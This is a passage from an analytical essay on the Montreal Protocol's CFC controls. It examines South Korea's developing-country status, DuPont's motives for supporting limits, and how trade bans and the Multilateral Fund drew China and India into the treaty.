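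An upper limit on relocation is possible even without ownership records for Latin America. Suppose that every tonne made in Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela in 1998 would otherwise have come from an industrialized country:

| 1998 | Article 5 production (tonnes) | Article 5 share of world production |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 100,800 | 69% |
| Without Latin American production | 81,000 | 55% |

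On this assumption, relocation would account for about 14 of the 64 percentage points that the Article 5 share had gained since 1986. That estimate is far too high, because the four countries together made fewer CFCs in 1998 than in 1986 and so added nothing to the growth.

Mexico could have expanded while its neighbours declined. Its average output of 11,200 tonnes was 7% of world production in 1997, so relocation there could account for at most 7 percentage points, and only if Mexico had started from zero. The true figure is probably much closer to zero than to 7. It could be substantially higher only if Western companies secretly owned much of the Asian industry, and neither the size of the Chinese plants nor the companies' survey suggests that they did.

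## South Korea and the developing-country threshold

South Korean companies, like those in China and India, built their CFC industry without a Western parent company. But when South Korea joined the treaty in 1992, it used too many CFCs per person to qualify for the grace period that China and India received. If that had not changed, its plants would have had to stop production by January 1996, fourteen years before China's and India's deadline.

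### The test

Article 5 sets two conditions. The first is that a country must be a developing country, a term the treaty does not define. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification* lists more than a dozen decisions in which the parties worked out which countries counted as developing.

The second is that its annual consumption of the substances in Annex A, the treaty's first list, must be below 0.3 kg per person. Annex A contains the five main CFCs and three halons, and consumption of each is weighted by its ODP.

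A developing country could qualify by being below the line on the day the treaty took effect for it, or at any later time until January 1, 1999. Those that started above the line could still qualify by cutting their consumption. Malta did so quickly. Its consumption fell from 1.08 kg per person in 1989 to 0.55 kg in 1990 and 0.28 kg in 1991, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). Once a country qualified, it had to stay below the line.

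South Korea had about 43.7 million people in 1992, which gives this ceiling:

43.7 million × 0.3 kg = 13,100 ODP tonnes

### Above the line and back

South Korea was far above its ceiling that year. In *Identifying Complementary Measures to Ensure the Maximum Realisation of Benefits*, a case study for the OECD, Lee and Whang (2006) found that the country's use of CFCs and halons fell by 69% between 1992 and 2001, to 7,214 tonnes. Consumption in 1992 must therefore have been about 23,300 tonnes (7,214 ÷ 0.31).

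South Korea does not appear in the Secretariat's country tables for 1989 to 1991, before it joined the treaty. For 1995 to 1997, Lee and Whang give separate tonnages for CFCs and halons, as well as the treaty's freeze levels. These levels are averages for the three years, 9,154 ODP tonnes for CFCs and 3,676 for halons. Comparing the tonnages with the freeze levels shows that a tonne of South Korean halon counted as about 8 ODP tonnes, and a tonne of CFCs as about 0.97. The single-year estimates below use those weights.

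| Year | Consumption of CFCs and halons | Population (millions) | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | about 23,300 tonnes (unweighted) | 43.7 | 0.53 kg |
| 1995 | about 13,600 ODP tonnes | 45.1 | 0.30 kg |
| 1996 | about 12,300 ODP tonnes | 45.5 | 0.27 kg |
| 1997 | about 12,600 ODP tonnes | 46.0 | 0.27 kg |

In August 1993 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat counted South Korea as one of only six developing countries outside Article 5. The parties confirmed its status that November in *Decision V/4*, but promised to revise it if new data justified a change. By their next meeting, in October 1994, the Secretariat was listing South Korea as an Article 5 country. No classification decision in the Secretariat's index names South Korea in its title, so the Secretariat probably made the change itself when new figures arrived.

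If those were figures for 1993, consumption had fallen by more than 40% in a year. A ban on some imports from May 1992 may explain part of the drop, especially if users had stockpiled before it began. South Korea may also have corrected its earlier data. Its consumption in 1995 was too close to the threshold for these estimates to show which side it was on.

Some governments disliked letting countries change groups. At a working group meeting in July 1994, several delegates argued that reclassified countries should keep to the industrialized countries' timetable and take no money from the Multilateral Fund. One thought that reclassification went against the spirit of the treaty. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1994) does not identify the objectors or the countries they had in mind. South Korea attended and disputed a factual point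 in the Secretariat's background note. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, it was also a member of the Implementation Committee, which had discussed the rules for reclassification the day before.

The chairman's draft let reclassified countries use the rest of the grace period but encouraged them not to. A disputed passage would have barred them from the fund. The final version, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, dropped the discouragement, excused these countries from contributing to the fund and only "urged" them not to request money for national programmes. This request did not apply to a country that the Secretariat had misclassified because its data were incomplete.

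It is unclear whether South Korea ever formally promised not to draw on the fund. But it was not one of the seven governments that signed closure agreements, even though it made about twice as many CFCs as Venezuela, which did sign one.

The extra time was valuable to South Korea even without the money. The country used about 45,400 tonnes of CFCs from 1996 to 2001, and its national plan allowed about 27,200 more by the end of 2009. If it had been classed as an industrialized country, it would have had to do without nearly all of those roughly 73,000 tonnes.

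### Why it joined

South Korea joined the treaty on February 27, 1992, according to its UNEP Ozone Secretariat country page. Article 5 status became much more valuable later that year, when the parties brought the industrialized countries' deadline forward to 1996.

Lee and Whang attribute South Korea's early action to the urgency of the ozone problem. Trade seems a more convincing reason, although the evidence is circumstantial. From 1993 the treaty's members were to stop selling CFCs to non-members and buying goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. South Korea exported such goods, and its large electronics industry used CFC-113 for cleaning. Local plants had nearly replaced imports of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 1994, yet the country still imported 1,654 tonnes of CFCs in 1995, presumably mostly CFC-113. Staying outside the treaty would have put both these exports and its CFC imports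 at risk.

South Korea joined while its consumption was above the developing-country threshold, so it accepted the industrialized countries' timetable, at least until it could reduce that consumption. Its willingness to do so also suggests that the threat mattered.

### A small industry

Lee and Whang do not name the producers, but their figures show how small the industry was. (The first column of their table is labelled "98", evidently a mistake for 1995.)

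| CFCs (tonnes) | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 9,746 | 1,654 | 1,038 | 10,362 |
| 1996 | 8,621 | 1,460 | 1,558 | 8,523 |
| 1997 | 9,239 | 896 | 752 | 9,383 |
| 1998 | 5,726 | 299 | 462 | 5,563 |
| 1999 | 7,238 | 439 | 179 | 7,498 |
| 2000 | 7,388 | 523 | 404 | 7,507 |
| 2001 | 7,527 | 353 | 999 | 6,881 |

A single 10,000-tonne plant could have made South Korea's entire output in any of these years. Production fell sharply in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, and partly recovered the following year. China, India and South Korea together made about 80,900 tonnes in 1998, and subtracting the Chinese and South Korean output leaves about 20,200 tonnes for India.

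South Korea's CFC exports ranged from 179 to 1,558 tonnes a year and averaged 770, although Lee and Whang describe them as staying at around 1,000 tonnes. The country exported about a tenth of its production, whereas Indian producers had aimed to export 70% of theirs. The buyers included the Philippines, Venezuela and China.

South Korea depended on foreign raw materials to make CFCs. In 1995 it imported 10,930 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, three-quarters of its supply, so the government's policy of favouring local products probably helped the CFC industry a good deal.

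### Controls at home

South Korea's government passed an ozone law in January 1992, and in May it banned imports of CFC-11, CFC-12 and halons. Domestic plants made all of these, so the ban protected them from foreign competition as well as reducing supply.

Producers, importers and exporters needed a licence from the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy. A committee under the ministry set national limits, and importers had to apply each November for a share of the next year's quota. The Republic of Korea's *Act on the Control, etc. of Manufacture of Specific Substances* (2007), a later version of the law, also required producers to get permission for the quantity they made and approval for their sales plans. Unlicensed production could lead to three years in prison, but the maximum fine was only 10 million won, about $11,000 at the time. Inspectors normally had to give seven days' notice.

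The ministry taxed the production and import of CFCs and halons at 1.5 to 30 cents per kilogram. The money went into a fund that made loans for research into substitutes and ways to destroy CFCs. Lee and Whang report that the fund had grown to $30 million by the end of 2000. Even at the top rate, the tax would have raised only about $17 million from 1995 to 2000, so the rest must have come from earlier years or from other income, such as interest. South Korea was therefore paying for at least part of its own phase-out.

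More than three-quarters of the 69% cut in consumption between 1992 and 2001 came by 1995. Article 5 countries did not yet face a freeze, so the treaty's main incentive was to get below 0.3 kg per person. Lee and Whang also report that production fell by 63% over the same period, but this is harder to believe because it would mean that South Korea made about 21,200 tonnes in 1992. It made only about 8,800 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1994.

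After 1995 consumption fell more slowly, but the national plan was still stricter than the treaty. The treaty allowed 9,154 ODP tonnes of CFCs a year until the end of 2004, while the plan allowed 7,328 in 2000 and 6,712 in 2001. Consumption in those years, converted with the same weights as before, was about 7,290 and 6,690, just within the plan. The treaty limit fell to 4,577 in 2005, 1,373 in 2007 and zero in 2010.

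When China closed most of its remaining plants in July 2007, the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Ozone layer issues* listed India and South Korea as the region's leading producers, with about 15,000 tonnes between them. That figure was probably out of date, because it fits the limits for 2005 and 2006, when each country could make about half its earlier output, much better than the limits for 2007. South Korea's CFC production was due to end in 2010 under both the treaty and its own plan. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16* records that the parties found South Korea in breach that year, but for small exports of HCFCs to a country that had not accepted the rules on them.

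### What a line per person does

In 1991 China had about 1.18 billion people, so the limit of 0.3 kg per person gave it a ceiling of 354,000 ODP tonnes. The European Community had consumed 343,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986, and the United States 364,000. China could have used about as much as either of them and still have counted as a low-consumption country. It actually used about 62,800 tonnes in 1991, or 0.05 kg per person. At 12% growth a year, it would have reached the ceiling in about 2006. Malta exceeded the per-person limit in 1989 with a total consumption of 380 tonnes.

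A per-person threshold makes little sense as a way to let only minor contributors to ozone depletion wait, because the ozone layer responds to total emissions. It is easier to defend as a rule of fairness, since the average American accounted for 1.46 kg in 1989 and the average Chinese for 0.03 kg. A limit on each country's total would have put China and probably India on the industrialized countries' timetable, giving them much less reason to join.

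The threshold was also a poor guide to which countries produced CFCs. Consumption excluded exported CFCs, so a country could export large amounts and still stay below the threshold. South Korea's CFC exports in 1995 lowered its consumption from about 0.32 to 0.30 kg per person. Exporting finished goods did not lower the figure. The CFC in a South Korean refrigerator sold in Germany counted as South Korean consumption, as did the CFC-113 used to clean circuit boards for foreign customers. This put South Korea, a fast-growing exporter of manufactured goods, at a disadvantage.

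Because the cutoff was sharp, a small difference in consumption or an error in the data could change a country's status. In 1993 the Secretariat was provisionally treating 40 developing countries with missing or incomplete data as Article 5 countries, while South Korea was outside the group. One delegate at the 1994 meeting objected that countries should not benefit from reporting late. The parties then limited provisional status to two years, with a possible extension of up to two more for countries that sought help with their data.

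The freeze that eventually constrained China was based on output from 1995 to 1997, so a country that made more CFCs in those years could make more later. South Korea had to stay under 0.3 kg per person while its baseline was being set, so it had little room to expand. China was so far below the limit that its plants could make as many CFCs as they could sell.

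## Did established producers want controls to hold back new rivals?

China's freedom to expand fits poorly with the suspicion that Western companies supported the treaty to protect themselves from cheap new competitors. The suspicion rests on four premises:

1. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity that newcomers could easily make.
2. International controls would hurt those newcomers more than the established producers.
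3. The established producers led in substitutes.
4. They understood this and supported controls because of it.

Economists call the general strategy "raising rivals' costs". A company can gain from a rule that makes its own production more expensive if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Suppose that an established producer can make a kilogram of a chemical for $1.00 and a newcomer can make it for $1.10. The established producer can't charge more than $1.10 without losing customers, so it earns at most 10 cents per kilogram. A new rule then adds 20 cents to its costs and 60 cents to the newcomer's. The established producer now spends $1.20 but can charge up to $1.70, so it earns up to 50 cents per kilogram. At that price, its total profit rises even if it loses almost four-fifths of its sales.

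Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, argue that regulation works best when the regulated companies benefit from it. They call such cases "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. But excluding newcomers is only one of many ways companies can benefit from a rule.

Most of the evidence about competition concerns Europe, where DuPont's rivals in the 1980s included ICI and Atochem. Evidence that DuPont wanted to constrain these rivals does not show how it viewed companies in India and China that might one day compete with it.

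### Thin margins, but few newcomers

CFCs were a small business for the companies that made them. Falkner puts them at 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, with below-average profit margins, so they must have contributed less than 2% of its profits. At Hoechst they made up 0.5% of annual sales, or about 200 million marks out of about 40 billion.

Maxwell and Briscoe trace the low margins to the American aerosol ban, which left US producers with idle plants. For more than a decade, CFC prices only kept pace with inflation, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts.

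New rivals had little to do with established producers' support for controls, since the Asian newcomers together made only about 1.4% of the world's CFCs in 1986. Shipping was also expensive relative to the price of CFCs, so companies made them near their large markets, and an Indian plant could not easily have undercut DuPont in Texas.

DuPont may still have worried about future competitors in developing countries. In the magazine article *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, Linden (1993) finds it far-fetched that the world's largest CFC producer overlooked the untapped demand for refrigeration there. If its managers saw that demand, they could also have foreseen local competitors. But neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Falkner quotes anyone at DuPont expressing this concern.

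### A treaty that let newcomers grow

The grace period put off the 50% cut for Indian and Chinese producers until 2008, so a company trying to shut them out would hardly have chosen it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of extra profit in 2008 was worth about 14 cents in 1987. The later amendments did require the newcomers to close, but long after the established producers had to.

Governments had discussed a worldwide cap on production capacity, which would have been a better way to keep newcomers out. Lothar Gündling wrote about the idea in a paper for a September 1986 workshop, published by UNEP (1986). Such a cap could have blocked new plants while letting existing ones run closer to full capacity. The treaty limited output instead, and let developing countries keep building plants.

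The ban on trade with non-members is better evidence for the suspicion. Negotiating documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the American delegation wanted trade restrictions to protect US industry and stop countries from profiting by staying outside the treaty. But a developing country could escape the restrictions by joining, and its producers could then use the grace period.

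Some American officials wanted to bind newcomers more tightly. The Interior Department and the White House science office asked for most or all potential CFC producers in developing countries to join the treaty. In an internal memo published by the National Security Archive, other officials described this demand as part of an effort to prevent an agreement. They thought wide participation desirable but advised against making it an absolute condition. Tellingly, opponents of the treaty were pressing this point, although DuPont could have made the same case in private.

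The timing also counts against the suspicion. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in September 1986. Six months later, the Commerce Department complained that the draft treaty was still unclear about how developing countries would be treated. Its questions are in a White House folder, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024). So when DuPont changed its position, it could not have known whether the treaty would restrain Indian and Chinese producers or let them expand.

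### How far ahead was DuPont?

Even a treaty generous to newcomers could have hurt them eventually if established producers controlled the substitutes. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, but estimates of its spending differ. Falkner gives about $70 million for the second half of the decade, while Linden gives $15 million. A DuPont spokeswoman also put the company's spending up to then at $15 million in the Los Angeles Times' report on the treaty's signing, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. A company accused of acting too slowly had no reason to understate its efforts, so the lower figure seems more likely. The higher one may include related work.

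DuPont nearly stopped its research into CFC substitutes around 1981. The substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay extra unless governments restricted CFCs. Ronald Reagan's election had made new restrictions unlikely. DuPont revived the programme in 1986 and, according to Falkner, spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company.

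Scholars disagree about how far DuPont had developed CFC substitutes before the ozone treaty. The blog post *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011) reproduces an exchange between Edward Parson, who wrote a 2003 history of the ozone negotiations, and the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. Parson argued that the advances that proved the substitutes workable came after governments had agreed to halve CFC production. Pielke replied that DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Both can be right, because after patenting a reaction, a company still has to build a working factory, and the substitute has to pass toxicity tests and work with customers' equipment.

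In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested whether the industry had been hiding a breakthrough. She counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes and compared them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, patents on the substitutes were few and their number was steady. Afterwards they rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, or by 135% using a more cautious method.

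The number of patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been holding back finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them immediately, so the gradual rise is good evidence that the industry as a whole had no secret stock. One company could still have been holding back a few valuable inventions.

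Statements by DuPont and the government in 1987 also suggest that there was no breakthrough. DuPont's spokeswoman said that it would take five to seven years to begin producing substitutes, and that they would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. The Commerce Department complained in March that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was relying on supplies of HFC-134a from an unnamed company, which was apparently not one of the five known CFC producers. By 1989 DuPont was far ahead of Indian companies, but it expected to start commercial production of HFC-134a at the end of 1990, only several months before ICI, its main British rival.

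*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) examines how companies can also use research to influence how strict a rule becomes. A company can make a ban look feasible by showing that a substitute works, or reckless by neglecting research. DuPont did something of both. It let research lapse when regulation was unlikely, which helped to keep a wider ban impractical. In 1988 it announced that it would give up CFCs, which the head of the EPA took as a sign that substitutes could soon be available.

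### DuPont changes its mind, twice

World CFC output rose by about 7% a year after the recession of 1982, but until 1986 DuPont maintained that the market was "mature" and would not grow much. According to Linden, frustrated EPA officials called a meeting in March 1986 and confronted the industry with three independent studies predicting growth.

That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began their own review. Maxwell and Briscoe report that growing CFC production led to significant ozone loss in almost every scenario the two scientists tested. Management accepted the scientists' conclusion that production should stay at its existing level. In 1980 DuPont had helped to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of CFC producers and users. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce the new position, then called for international limits in September.

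The change in DuPont's position was limited. In its position statement, DuPont (1986) still saw no immediate danger at the emission levels of the time, but it was concerned that emissions might grow to three to five times those levels. It asked for a limit on growth, and a year later its spokeswoman said the cuts in the treaty were unnecessary.

A limit on growth could still be profitable for existing producers, because when governments restrict supply and divide the quotas among them, prices rise and nobody else can enter the restricted market. Maxwell and Briscoe also found that DuPont officials understood the commercial appeal of substitutes, which they expected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Making the substitutes required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, so DuPont would face fewer competitors. This is the best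 evidence that DuPont saw an advantage in regulation. But DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when the EPA was proposing ten, which suggests it was not in a hurry to replace CFCs.

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in early March, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. On March 15 a group of scientists called the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont give up CFCs almost entirely, and management agreed within a week. DuPont announced the decision on March 24.

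The senators had asked DuPont to stop alone, which would have handed its customers to competitors, so Heckert's refusal does not show that the company had no interest in using regulation against its rivals. The speed of DuPont's reversal is better evidence, because it suggests that the panel's findings mattered. A DuPont manager, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be literally true, but DuPont had already considered the commercial case for substitutes in 1986. One of its vice-presidents also urged colleagues to announce the phase-out before a competitor could take the credit.

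Falkner points out that the panel's findings did not require any particular policy, and that most CFC users still defended the existing treaty. In his view, DuPont expected stricter rules and wanted to influence how they worked. DuPont had based its 1986 position on future growth in emissions, so evidence of damage at existing levels removed its main argument for continuing to make CFCs.

### The other established producers

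Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, and ICI's home government was among the most reluctant. At talks in Vienna in February 1987, the chief American negotiator accused some representatives of the European chemical industry of trying to delay an agreement. Yet ICI and Atochem had as much reason as DuPont to want controls if low-cost newcomers threatened all established producers.

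European producers suspected that DuPont changed its position because it had made a technical breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only at a level that left room for growth. Their main worry was evidently DuPont rather than India or China.

Once the treaty was in place, the companies' strategies diverged. ICI moved quickly into HFCs and avoided building more HCFC capacity, while DuPont and Atochem invested in both. Hoechst went furthest in giving up CFCs. In December 1988 it endorsed an eventual phase-out, the following April it set a target of 1995, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop production. Falkner explains that Hoechst was moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialties and did not want bad publicity over such a small business. Hoechst and Solvay also urged the German government to seek equal cuts across Europe,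 which again suggests that they were concerned about competitors in neighbouring countries.

The motives of the Japanese producers are much harder to judge. Falkner describes only the position of their government, which wanted to keep HCFCs available for a long time and preferred 2000 to 1997 as the deadline for CFCs. Japan relied unusually heavily on CFC-113, which chemical companies found the hardest of the main CFCs to replace, so its producers had good reason to be cautious. But a government's negotiating position is weak evidence of what companies wanted, and even weaker evidence of their motives.

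### Afraid of a law for Americans only

American producers had a more immediate reason to want a treaty. They faced the prospect of strict limits that applied only to them, and they had already learned from the aerosol ban what such limits could cost. By 1986 Steed and the director of the Alliance believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted.

Government officials also warned, in a 1987 memo published by the National Security Archive, that without a treaty, Congress and the courts might force cuts on American companies alone, putting them at a disadvantage abroad. The head of the EPA had earlier called for a 95% cut in CFC production. When the agency proposed rules in December 1987 that only matched the treaty's 50% cut, the Alliance praised them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

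Fear of an American law and a wish to raise rivals' costs both predict that DuPont would support the treaty in 1986. They differ in how DuPont should have ranked the alternatives:

| DuPont's motive | Best outcome | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | International controls | No controls | US-only controls |
| Fear of US-only law | No controls | International controls | US-only controls |

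DuPont's conduct from 1981 to 1985, when American regulation was unlikely, fits fear of a US-only law much better than a wish to hurt its rivals. CFC-11 and CFC-12 already had low margins, and DuPont had already identified HFC-134a as a substitute. If it had wanted controls to hurt its rivals, it should have kept up its research and encouraged negotiations. Instead, it let the research lapse and insisted that the market was hardly growing, which made controls seem less urgent.

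The test isn't perfect, because DuPont may have thought an international agreement was hopeless in those years, or may have realized only later how profitable the substitutes could be. But neither possibility explains why it argued so actively against regulation.

DuPont supported the treaty only after US officials had assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. Protecting American companies from foreign competitors is also commercial self-interest, but wanting all producers to face the same costs is different from wanting rivals to face higher ones.

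According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the US Trade Representative was among those who tried to weaken the treaty, until Reagan overruled them. The Commerce Department was also sceptical. Officials responsible for trade should have strongly supported the treaty if it plainly favoured American industry. They may have misjudged the industry's interests, but their attitude suggests that any advantage over foreign rivals was not obvious at the time.

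Scientific evidence explains DuPont's 1988 decision better than its 1986 one. In 1986 scientists still disagreed about what was causing the ozone hole, and DuPont's review relied on growth forecasts that the company had long resisted. By March 1988 there was evidence of ozone loss over populated regions. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Falkner quotes, attributes the later tightening of the treaty to unprecedented ozone losses and rapid progress with alternatives. Falkner gives corporate decisions more weight than she does, but he too rejects the idea that economic interests alone explain the treaty.

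DuPont's reputation was also at stake. In the 1970s it had promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. After the panel's report, which one of its own scientists had helped to write, continuing to make CFCs would have meant breaking that promise to protect less than 2% of its profits. The same facts could have hurt DuPont in a lawsuit, but neither Falkner nor Maxwell and Briscoe offer evidence that fear of liability drove the decision.

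### What the producers gained

Established producers could benefit from the treaty without having supported it for that reason. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* presents DuPont as an early example of a company that helped shape regulation to its advantage. Showing that DuPont wanted to hold back new rivals would require more specific evidence, such as a memo about Asian competition or a campaign for a shorter grace period.

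The closest thing to evidence that established producers wanted to hold back rivals is the dispute over technology at the London meeting in 1990. Developing countries wanted access to the substitutes, but governments rejected compulsory licensing, which Maxwell and Briscoe say protected DuPont and other companies. Patents and high fees then held back Indian and South Korean producers. But by 1990 the leading companies had already decided to leave the CFC business. Companies that only wanted to recover their research costs would also have opposed compulsory licensing, so their opposition is weak evidence of why they had supported controls on CFCs.

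DuPont gained less from substitutes than it had hoped. It had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, but Congress restricted HCFCs too and taxed some of the extra profit that producers made as CFCs became scarce. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Hoechst lost much of its expected market for HFC-134a when German refrigerator makers chose hydrocarbons.

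By then, DuPont showed little interest in protecting its CFC sales from rivals. It planned to stop production in 1994, before the treaty required it, but American car makers complained that drivers would struggle to get their air conditioners serviced, and the US government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

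## Why the new producers joined the treaty

Unlike DuPont, which could hope to sell substitutes once CFCs were gone, Chinese and Indian producers had none to sell, and their governments at first stayed outside the treaty. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting in 1990, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

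China and India used few CFCs for their size. UNEP figures reprinted by the OECD put 1986 consumption of CFCs and halons at 46,600 ODP tonnes in China and 2,390 in India. (The Chinese figure is nearly twice what the World Bank's growth rate of 12% a year implies, so Chinese consumption may have grown more slowly than the bank reported.) But the two countries had almost 40% of the world's people. If both had reached 0.3 kg per person, about a fifth of the American level, they would have used about 610,000 ODP tonnes a year. The 50% cut agreed in 1987 would have removed about 508,000 tonnes from the industrialized countries' CFC output, so growth in China and India alone could have cancelled the cut. As non-members, they faced no limit on production and could sell to each other and to every other country outside the treaty.

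### The trade bans

The negotiators foresaw some of this in 1987 and included Article 4 in the treaty, which restricts trade between members and non-members. UNEP's *Article 4* contains the original rules.

| Type of trade with non-members | Rule agreed in 1987 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs and halons | Banned from January 1990 | Took effect on time |
| Exports of CFCs and halons | Banned from January 1993, but only for developing-country members | Extended to all members |
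| Imports of goods containing them | List of goods due by 1992, ban a year later | Ban on six categories of goods due by May 1993 |
| Imports of goods made with them | Feasibility study due by 1994 | Dropped in 1993 |
| Exports of technology | Members to "discourage" them and give no new subsidies | Wording slightly strengthened |

Industrialized members could at first go on exporting CFCs to non-members, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract these exports when they calculated their consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 10 to a non-member would have a consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 90, so the sale counted against its limit. The later text, also in UNEP's *Article 4*, bans the exports.

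The six categories of goods included refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols, fire extinguishers and insulation panels. Goods made with CFCs but not containing them were a much larger group, from electronics to frozen food. The treaty's technical experts concluded that detecting traces of CFCs in these goods would cost far more than it was worth, and that many electronic goods had none. For several years, though, exporters of electronics could not be sure that their products would be exempt from the treaty's trade restrictions.

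The rule on technology was the weakest. Members only had to discourage exports, and the process for making CFCs was public anyway.

Non-members could avoid the bans on imports from them if they supplied data showing that they complied with the treaty's limits and the parties agreed. The bans were therefore aimed at countries that kept expanding CFC production, whether or not they had signed. By 1997 no government had challenged the bans at the World Trade Organization.

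### More time, then money

The grace period made joining cheaper by letting countries delay the costs. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a cost paid in ten years counts for 39% as much as the same cost paid now (1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰ = 0.39).

From 1993, the treaty's trade bans stopped members from selling CFCs to countries that hadn't joined. A developing country that joined could keep buying them until 2010, so for those without their own CFC plants, joining was the best way to keep using CFCs.

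The 1987 text already included the grace period and the trade bans, yet few developing countries signed. In London in 1990, governments added the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialized countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra costs the treaty imposes on a country. If a refrigerator factory spends $2 million on new equipment but saves $500,000 on chemicals, the incremental cost is $1.5 million.

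Governments set the fund's budget for 1991 to 1993 at $160 million, plus $80 million that depended on China and India joining the treaty. The full $240 million was less than half of the more than $500 million that American companies earned from CFC sales in 1987. The budget grew to $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999.

Developing countries also got equal power over the fund's money. They hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and a decision needs the support of both developing and developed countries. The amended treaty states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on the financial help and technology they receive. China and India could cite this provision if the payments stopped.

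### Barrett's tipping point

The trade bans could become more powerful as more countries joined. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* treats protecting the ozone layer as a problem in which each country would rather leave the work to others. With trade sanctions against outsiders, however, each country prefers to join if enough others do.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a country trades CFCs and related goods with 100 others, and that each of these relationships is worth 1 unit to it. Joining the treaty costs 30 units, because the country has to replace its CFCs. Members trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If *k* of the other countries are members, the payoffs are:

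joining: *k* − 30

staying out: 100 − *k*

Every country does better by joining when the number of members, *k*, is above the tipping point of 65, and by staying out when it is below. With 20 members, a country that joins gets −10, while one that stays out gets 80. With 90 members, a country gets 60 by joining and only 10 by staying out.

Such a scheme can fail at the start, since nobody wants to be among the first 65. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied a similar problem with tariffs instead of bans. In their laboratory experiments, players tried to link trade to cooperation less often when the link needed majority support than when they could make it on their own, but their attempts were more likely to succeed. The ozone treaty had a safeguard of this kind, because it could take effect only after a minimum number of countries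 had ratified it.

The treaty's first members also included the European Community, the United States and Japan, which made 82% of the world's CFCs in 1986 and were the largest markets for refrigerators and electronics. For a country that exported mainly to them, joining became better than staying out very early, regardless of how many other countries had joined.

Stopping trade hurts both sides, so a threat to do it also has to be credible. Barrett argues that this one was credible because members feared "trade leakage", the shift of CFC production and use to countries outside the treaty. Cutting off trade with those countries protected members' industries as well as the ozone layer.

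### Large home markets

The main objection is that a large country can do without much of this trade. The example can include this by letting the value of each trading relationship vary. If each is worth *t*, and the net cost of joining is *c*, a country joins when:

*k* > 50 + *c* ÷ 2*t*

Suppose a country with a large home market gets only 0.2 units from each relationship, and a fund may pay 20 of the 30 units that joining costs.

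| Country | Net cost of joining | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter, no payment | 30 | more than 65 |
| Exporter, with payment | 10 | more than 55 |
| Large home market, no payment | 30 | more than 125 (impossible) |
| Large home market, with payment | 10 | more than 75 |

The exporter will join without payment once enough other countries have. The country with the large home market will never join without payment, because it would lose too little trade even if the treaty had 100 members. With the payment, it joins too, but only after most others have. The numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern matches the OECD's view that the bans did not give large economies that could make all their own CFCs enough reason to join.

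China still relied on imported CFCs in the early 1990s, so a ban on exports to China from January 1993 would have caused a shortage. That made the threat strong for a few years. In the longer run, though, the ban was likely to backfire, because it would have left the whole home market to Chinese producers, just as South Korea's import ban did for its own producers.

### China's ministries

China's interest in the treaty began with scientists. Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, started to study ozone depletion in 1984. According to Zhao and Ortolano, this work led Song Jian, the head of the State Science and Technology Commission, to send observers to a UNEP meeting in Rome in May 1986.

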